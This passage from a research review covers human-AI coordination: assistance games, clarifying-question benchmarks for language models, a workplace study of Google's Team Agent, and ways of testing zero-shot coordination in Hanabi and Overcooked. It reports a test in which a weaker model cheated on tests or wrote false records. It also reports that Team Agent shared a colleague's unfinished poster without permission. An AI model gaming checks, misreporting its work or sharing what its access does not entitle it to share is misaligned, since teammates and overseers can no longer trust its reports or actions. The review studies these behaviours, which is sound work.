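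A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, barely worked. An assistant that doesn't yet know the house usually places blocks wrongly, so the clearest early lesson was to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated predicting the goal from choosing actions. They extended AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go through self-play and search:

1. A neural network reads the history $h$ of the game so far. It predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and it also suggests actions and estimates future reward.
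2. A search tries out sequences of actions. It draws the person's moves from the network's predictions and scores each step by its expected reward,
$$\hat{R} = \sum_\theta \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$
where $h'$ is the history after both players have acted.
3. The assistant acts on the result of the search. Training then adjusts the network towards the search's choices, the person's actual moves and the true plan.

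Considered by itself, a block that is right with probability $q$ earns $2q - 1$ points on average, so it is worth placing if the assistant is more than 50% sure it is right. A simulated person completed 71% of the house alone and 80% with the AssistanceZero assistant, which built 27% of the house itself. The best PPO assistant built 7%.

The team also trained two assistants by imitation, roughly as companies build language-model assistants. One learned to predict a builder's next move without seeing the plan, much as autocomplete predicts text. The other had further training on recordings of an expert human assistant. The table shows results with a simulated person.

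| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then expert examples | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built one house several times, in random order: alone, with the AI trained on expert examples, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the AI trained on examples at 1.7, and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone ($p < 0.05$). Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

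The imitator was a weak comparison because it learned from only nine recorded games of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test full training on human feedback, which they found hard to apply to single building moves. So the study shows that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals, but not that they work better than the way companies train assistants today.

The choice of simulated person strongly affected the results, as one would expect from the objection to Shah. After ten minutes, real people had finished 80% of a house. Models of people trained only to maximise reward had finished at least 99%, and a behaviour clone only 41%. A model that combined the clone with piKL, the planning method from Diplomacy, had finished 75%. Assistants trained with piKL models worked best across all the simulated people, and those trained with pure reward maximisers worked worst.

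Shah's view gets some support here too, because piKL comes from research in which every player knows the rewards. People also seem to have done little to teach the assistant. A clone trained on people building alone predicted the moves of people with an assistant almost as well as a clone trained on games with an assistant (an error of 2.15 against 2.06). The evidence is weak, because each clone learned from only nine games, and people may teach more when they can talk.

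### Language models that have to ask

Language models can ask people what they want, but they often don't ask enough. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), simulated users start with vague requests, such as "I need something to keep him busy" from a user who wants a particular toy excavator. The model talks to the user and then has to pick the right task from 15 candidates. Fourteen models averaged between 22% and 32% in three kinds of task, while people reached 48%. The GPT-5.4 models usually stopped asking within about two turns. The models tested were from early 2026 and had their reasoning turned off or set as low as possible, so current models may do better.

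Newer models still have trouble when the missing information is a fact rather than a preference. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 planning tasks in which an operator knows things that the records leave out. In one task, the AI plans rides for two vehicles. The records allow vehicle 1 to return at 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 also has to be back early, by 10:40, but this doesn't affect the best plan. A good assistant asks about the facts that would change the plan.

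Tang and colleagues calculate how much each fact $h$ matters. Let $\ell_0(x)$ be the loss from plan $x$ if the fact doesn't hold and $\ell_h(x)$ the loss if it does, from 0 for the best plan to 1 for a plan that nobody can carry out. The cost of not knowing $h$ is the loss of the safest plan:

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell_0(x),\, \ell_h(x)\}.$$

If the same plan is best whatever the answer, $\Delta_h$ is 0 and the question isn't worth asking. The table shows how four models performed with a simulated operator that the team based on real people.

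| Model | Questions per task | First plans that can't be carried out | Average loss | Average loss if told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models could mostly solve the problems once they had the facts, but they missed many of the facts they needed. The three models that asked questions regularly uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar facts that didn't. On the larger tasks, Sol asked about 11 questions but learned only 37% of what it needed.

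The test is harder than many real conversations because its rules let the operator answer only questions about specific objects. A helpful colleague would answer "is there anything else I should know?", but the operator gives no useful reply. In another way, people are harder to work with than the usual simulated user. When 19 people played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. An assistant may therefore not be able to count on people to correct its plans easily.

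Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have language models make the kind of calculation in the soup example. Their method, REVOIR, has a model list possible intentions, weigh each by how well it fits the conversation, and simulate the user's answers to possible questions. It asks only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\left[V^{\text{act}}(b')\right] - C > V^{\text{act}}(b),$$

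where $V^{\text{act}}$ is the value of acting on a belief, $b'$ is the belief after the answer, and $C$ is the cost to the user of reading and answering the question. In a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It even did better than always asking. Ordinary reasoning models asked less often the longer they reasoned. The users were again language models, and REVOIR's estimates are only as good as its picture of how users answer.

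Assistants also have to take over work from others. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested models with teammates that were not people. In some tests, a model inherited a job from a weaker model that had cheated on its tests or written a false record. The model passed if it checked the work, repaired it and told the team honestly. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of these tests and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 64%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 87% on other tests, in which a teammate had the deciding fact without realising that it mattered. That is far better than its results on the planning tasks, probably because those contain many more things to ask about.

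### An AI teammate in real workplaces

An assistance game has one person with one goal. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI called Team Agent, which Google gave to more than 20 of its own teams over five months. Team Agent read shared chats and documents, and it could file bug reports, schedule meetings and send messages without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams. One called Team Agent a "lifesaver", while others ignored it or moved their conversations elsewhere.

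Many of the problems came from unwritten rules. Team Agent treated old notes as current policy and flagged differences between successive versions of a document as errors, so developers arrived one morning to find many pointless comments. It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. When a participant told colleagues that a poster was coming along well, the agent posted a link to it, though the poster wasn't ready for anyone to see. The agent's access to the file did not imply permission to share it.

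An assistance game could in principle include such rules in the person's goal, but an AI that doesn't suspect a rule exists won't ask about it. The poster also involved other people. In an assistance game, the AI should learn the person's secret and act on it, but in a team, it may have to keep something it knows from some of its own users. Google's developers dealt with this by keeping private conversations out of Team Agent's group work. One participant objected that a good programme manager uses what people say in private without repeating it.

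It was also unclear whose goals Team Agent should serve. One participant said, "Imagine you have an intern, but there's nine people on the team" giving it instructions. Some people wanted it to challenge them when they were wrong, while others thought only a manager should do that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention only as an idea for later research a robot that serves a group with competing aims. Better inference can't settle this, because an AI that knew exactly what all nine people wanted would still have to choose whose goals to serve when they conflict.

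Team Agent also changed how people behaved towards each other. Some colleagues stopped answering requests for help in the chat because they assumed the AI was handling them. Others felt watched and moved sensitive discussions to private channels. An assistant that learns goals by observing people loses information when they start to avoid being observed. Several participants wanted Team Agent to earn its independence as a new employee would, and one team limited it to low-stakes tasks where they could correct its mistakes.

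These interviews can't show how common each problem was, because the researchers chose participants with both good and bad opinions of Team Agent, all at one company. Team Agent's designers had also made it unusually forward to see how people would react. A more reserved assistant would probably have annoyed fewer people, but it would still have had to work out which people to listen to.

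## How coordination with people is measured

Google learned about Team Agent's pointless comments because real teams worked with it for months. Researchers who compare training methods rarely have that chance, because studies with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. They mostly pair their agents with other programs instead. The less these tests resemble working with real people, the weaker a high score is as evidence that an agent coordinates well with them.

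### Self-play and inter-seed cross-play

A high self-play score shows that an agent can play and that its conventions work when both partners follow them, but it doesn't measure how well the agent plays with other partners. When Bard and colleagues introduced Hanabi as a test, they paired learning agents from separate training runs, and these teams scored only slightly above zero. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), which surveys published results, reports that one of these agents had averaged 22.7 with copies of itself.

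A high inter-seed cross-play score shows that separate runs of a training method produce agents that are compatible with each other, which zero-shot coordination requires. If half the runs produce drivers who keep left and half produce drivers who keep right, no fixed partner can suit them all, and a designer can't predict which kind a new run will produce.

In the strict definition of zero-shot coordination, the partner comes from another run of the same method, so the inter-seed score measures almost exactly what the designers want. The score is not sufficient when the partner can come from elsewhere, as a person does. If agents from every run learn to keep to the left of the road, their score is perfect, but they will all fail where people keep to the right. Similarly, the high-entropy agents in Hanabi agreed almost perfectly across runs but played badly with bots trained on human games.

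A low inter-seed score doesn't prove that an agent will fail with people. Suppose a driver always waits for the other driver to choose a side. Two such drivers get stuck, but each does well with a person who picks a side.

### Choosing simulated partners

Researchers can also test an agent with simulated partners that it never met in training. A high score then shows that the agent can handle that particular set of partners, so the choice of partners matters a great deal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, point out that partners built by the same procedure as the training partners are hardly unfamiliar. Their toolkit chooses test partners for Overcooked as follows:

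1. Train up to 194 candidates. Each receives the game's reward plus bonuses or penalties for up to three kinds of event, such as picking up a dish. Its teammate receives only the game's reward and learns a best response.
2. Discard candidates that can't deliver a soup even with this teammate.
3. Count how often each event occurs in the best response's play, and write the counts for candidate $i$ as a list $\theta_i$. Then look for up to 30 candidates for which the matrix $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$ has the largest determinant.
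4. Add half-trained versions of the chosen partners.

The determinant is large if the best responses differ and zero if one of them is a combination of the others. The method compares best responses because partners can differ in ways that don't matter to a teammate. For example, two cooks who refuse to touch dishes and differ only in the route they walk may both need a teammate who handles the dishes.

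The toolkit then divides the agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response:

$$\frac{J(\pi, \pi_k)}{J(\text{BR}(\pi_k), \pi_k)}.$$

An average of raw scores does not account for how many points were achievable with each partner. An agent that earns 60 points with a clumsy partner may have done as well as anyone could, but 60 points is a poor result with a partner who could have reached 200.

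Wang and colleagues checked the toolkit by having 145 people play with seven agents in two kitchens. The table shows how five of the training methods ranked in Counter Circuit with different kinds of partner.

| Method | People | ZSC-Eval partners | Human proxy | Self-play partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum entropy population | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
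| COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Plain self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A researcher who tested only with self-play partners would have chosen COLE, which came fourth with people. The rank correlation with the human results, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, was 1.00 for the ZSC-Eval partners, 0.60 for the human proxy and 0.10 for the self-play partners. Plain self-play came last with every kind of partner, which raises the correlations for the two weaker tests. Without that method, the correlation falls to 0.2 for the human proxy and −0.8 for the self-play partners.

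A random ordering of the four remaining methods would match the human ordering one time in 24, so a perfect match in one kitchen is encouraging but not conclusive. In Coordination Ring, the ZSC-Eval partners and the human proxy did equally well, each with a correlation of 0.90.

ZSC-Eval may also favour Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which builds its training partners in nearly the same way as the toolkit builds its test partners. The method came first in 48% of the toolkit's Overcooked rankings. It also did well with people in the ZSC-Eval study, but it had the lowest score of four methods in the human study of CooT.

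### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Human proxies are closer to people because they learn from human play. For years, research groups that built such proxies for Hanabi kept them private, so other groups couldn't repeat their tests. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) created a common test in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. They released only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, partly to encourage methods that need little human data.

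The team used the full collection to build four bots, two for each number of players. First, they trained a neural network with a memory by behaviour cloning. The network then continued to train in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the clone:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi\right).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}$ is the usual self-play loss, and $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.3. The clones alone were brittle and lost all their lives in 11–18% of two-player games and 66–76% of three-player games. After self-play, the bots lost all their lives in at most 0.34% of games.

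The two-player bots averaged about 22.8 when paired with copies of themselves, close to the 23.1 that people averaged in the recorded games. In 63% of cases, the bots chose the same action as the person had, compared with 67% for the clones. Agents trained without the penalty coordinated badly with both the bots and the clones.

Researchers can't download the bots. They register an experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games over the internet. These limits make it hard to tune an agent to the bots. A public leaderboard shows the result. In an optional second part, the agent predicts people's moves in games that the team has kept private.

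The table shows the first results as means, with medians in brackets. A lost game counts as zero.

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, four levels | 21.04 (22) | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-play | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Clone improved by self-play | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
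| Plain self-play | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| Clone | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |

With two players, off-belief learning used no human data but beat every method that used the released games. The small number of released games seems to be the main obstacle for those methods, because a best response to a clone of the full collection scored 22.59, but that clone had the advantage of learning from the same games as the bots. Of these methods, the ordinary clone predicted people's moves best but was the worst partner, so predicting people well isn't enough to play well with them.

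Other-play's median shows that it usually did well with two players, but its low mean shows that it lost many games completely. Small differences in the table mean little because plain self-play and Fictitious Co-Play each had only one training run. When Chirra and colleagues tested four runs of plain self-play with these bots, the average was 13.60 rather than 10.16. Language models have also improved since DeepSeek-R1, which played only 100 games. The hybrids that Chirra and colleagues built from a coding agent's programs reached 21.75.

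Two stand-ins for the same group of people can give opposite results. Players on hanab.live follow the H-Group conventions, and so does Will-Hanabi. Yet agents trained by off-belief learning did well with bots based on recorded hanab.live games and badly with Will-Hanabi. One possible reason is that the recorded players mixed and adapted the conventions, while Will-Hanabi applies one set strictly. Only games with people could show which stand-in is more realistic.

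### Fixed bots and people who learn

Dizdarević and colleagues argue that a bot with fixed weights can still adapt, because its memory lets it respond to an unexpected move for the rest of the game. But unlike a person, the bot starts every game afresh. Suppose an AI that always keeps right meets a person who is used to keeping left, on ten mornings in a row. They fail on the first morning, the person switches, and they succeed on the next nine, for an average score of 0.9. If a fixed bot that keeps left took the person's place, it would fail all ten times.

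People also learn the game itself. In the 2021 study by Siu and colleagues, participants played three games with one AI and then three with another. Scores were significantly higher in the second set ($p = 0.009$). The partner had changed, so people must have improved in ways that carried over to the new one.

Human partners, unlike fixed bots, can also get frustrated and stop trying. One participant said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is," after an agent had ignored several hints.

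Play with a fixed bot is therefore a reasonable test of how an agent would do in a first game with an experienced player. As a test of a longer partnership, it may underrate an agent whose habits are easy to learn and overrate one that people find exasperating. Dizdarević and colleagues say their bots must ultimately be tested in direct play with people, which they left for later work.

### The speed of the AI

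Live studies need no stand-in for the human partner, but their results depend on conditions that have little to do with how the AI was trained. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, show that the AI's speed is one such condition. They recruited 436 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and kept the data from 300. Some played Overcooked in pairs, and others played with an AI trained by self-play. The AI acted on every frame of the game in one study, while in the other the same AI waited between actions for as long as people typically do.

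The researchers divided the mixed team's deliveries by those of the better uniform team:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{X_{\text{mixed}}}{\max(X_{\text{people}},\, X_{\text{AI}})}.$$

A value above 1 would mean that a person and an AI together did better than both a pair of people and a pair of AIs. The result was 0.13 with the fast AI and 0.75 with the slowed one. Even with the slowed AI, mixed teams did worse than pairs of people ($p = 0.04$).

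The ratio exaggerates the improvement, because pairs of fast AIs set a higher standard than pairs of slow ones. The division of work is easier to interpret. People did more than half of every task when they played with the fast AI. The slowed AI did more of the onion work, and people concentrated on filling and delivering dishes.

The AI had trained only with partners that acted as fast as it did, so a person was a very unusual partner when the game ran at full speed. This affects comparisons of training methods. If Fictitious Co-Play beats plain self-play in a live study at full speed, the reason may be that its agent is used to slow partners, having practised with half-trained ones that waste time, rather than that it handles unfamiliar conventions better.

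Researchers can separate these explanations by testing each method at several speeds, including human speed. Some studies already slow their agents down, including the TALENTS study in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*. Roessling and colleagues tested only one policy, so nobody yet knows whether speed changes the ranking of methods.

### When people prefer the partner with the lower score

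Human players may also judge a partner by more than the score. In the 2021 study by Siu and colleagues, 29 people played Hanabi with an other-play agent and with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules, without knowing which was which. Their scores with the two agents did not differ significantly ($p = 0.71$), but they clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted and understood it more, and even considered it the better player.

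The three participants who scored 24 in a game with other-play all gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with other-play, but 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. One complaint about other-play was "I gave him information and he just throws it away". The 19 experienced players rated other-play much lower than the ten novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. The study had too few people to show that the two agents were equally good, but it does show that a high score doesn't guarantee approval.

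*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study by the same group, with 241 people and eight agents. The results only partly confirm those of the 2021 study. This time, SmartBot and other-play received similar ratings for teamwork. The difference may lie in the participants, since those who disliked other-play in 2021 were mainly experienced players. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, so people don't object to partners simply because they are learned.

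Score and rating were again weakly correlated, at 0.35, or 0.20 when an agent that played at random was excluded. At 0.20, the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Obvious mistakes seem to matter to participants more than their effect on the score would suggest. Participants could press a button when a move seemed questionable, and 43% of the presses after the AI had played a card concerned cards that it already had enough information to identify as unplayable.

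Siu and colleagues also conclude that an agent's scores with other AIs predict its ratings better than its scores with people do. For self-play scores, this is true only if the random agent is included (0.45 for self-play against 0.35 for scores with people). Without it, scores with people predict ratings better (0.20 against 0.17). Scores with agents built by other methods had no significant link to ratings once the random agent was left out. All these comparisons rest on a handful of agents, too few to show much about which properties people like.

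Team scores and people's preferences often agree. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people's rankings largely matched the scores. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), a new agent improved the team's results and was the first choice of 48 of 66 participants. But in Overcooked, Jha and colleagues found that people scored highest with E3T but found the cross-environment agent less frustrating.

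Ratings are hard to compare across studies that ask different questions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers standard questionnaires and checks them with data from 409 people, 94 of whom had played Hanabi with another person and with two programs.

### Small samples, short games and familiar kitchens

Many live studies are too small to detect moderate differences. Carroll and colleagues, for example, divided 60 people among three AI partners, or about 20 each. By a common rule of thumb, a comparison of two groups of $n$ people can reliably detect a difference of about $4/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, or 0.9 for groups of 20. A study needs fewer people if everyone plays with every agent, but habits learned with one partner may then affect play with the next.

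Crowd workers make larger samples affordable, but researchers often have to discard much of the data. Roessling and colleagues excluded people with missing data and people who never completed a key task, such as delivering a dish. This removed 10% of the participants who played with the fast AI and 22% of those who played with the slow one. If some of them gave up because coordination had failed, excluding them makes coordination look better than it was. The study of TALENTS began with 119 people. Based on the degrees of freedom in an earlier report, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), about 86 remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings.

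Sessions are also short. People spent about a minute per game with each agent in Wang and colleagues' study, four minutes in the study of TALENTS, and 200 steps in the 73-person study by Zhang and colleagues. CooT kept improving over about 15 games with a partner, so a single short game would leave much of its ability unmeasured. It also wouldn't show when a person learns an agent's habits or loses patience with them.

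Wang and colleagues ran all their human games in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, the same two kitchens that Jha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used. Which method ranked first with people depended on the kitchen. Hidden-Utility Self-Play came first in Counter Circuit and third in Coordination Ring, while the maximum entropy method came third in Counter Circuit and first in Coordination Ring.

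Adding the other original kitchens may not help much in comparing methods. In simulation, Wang and colleagues found that the methods hardly differ in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where even plain self-play does well. The differences grew when they added more recipes or made the cooks share more of the kitchen.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that few researchers have directly checked whether rankings from cross-play hold when agents play with people. The paper describes a planned test with 100 participants, who will each play alone and with four types of agent. Comparing each person's results with their solo score should show whether an agent helps that person at all, which a comparison between agents can't show.
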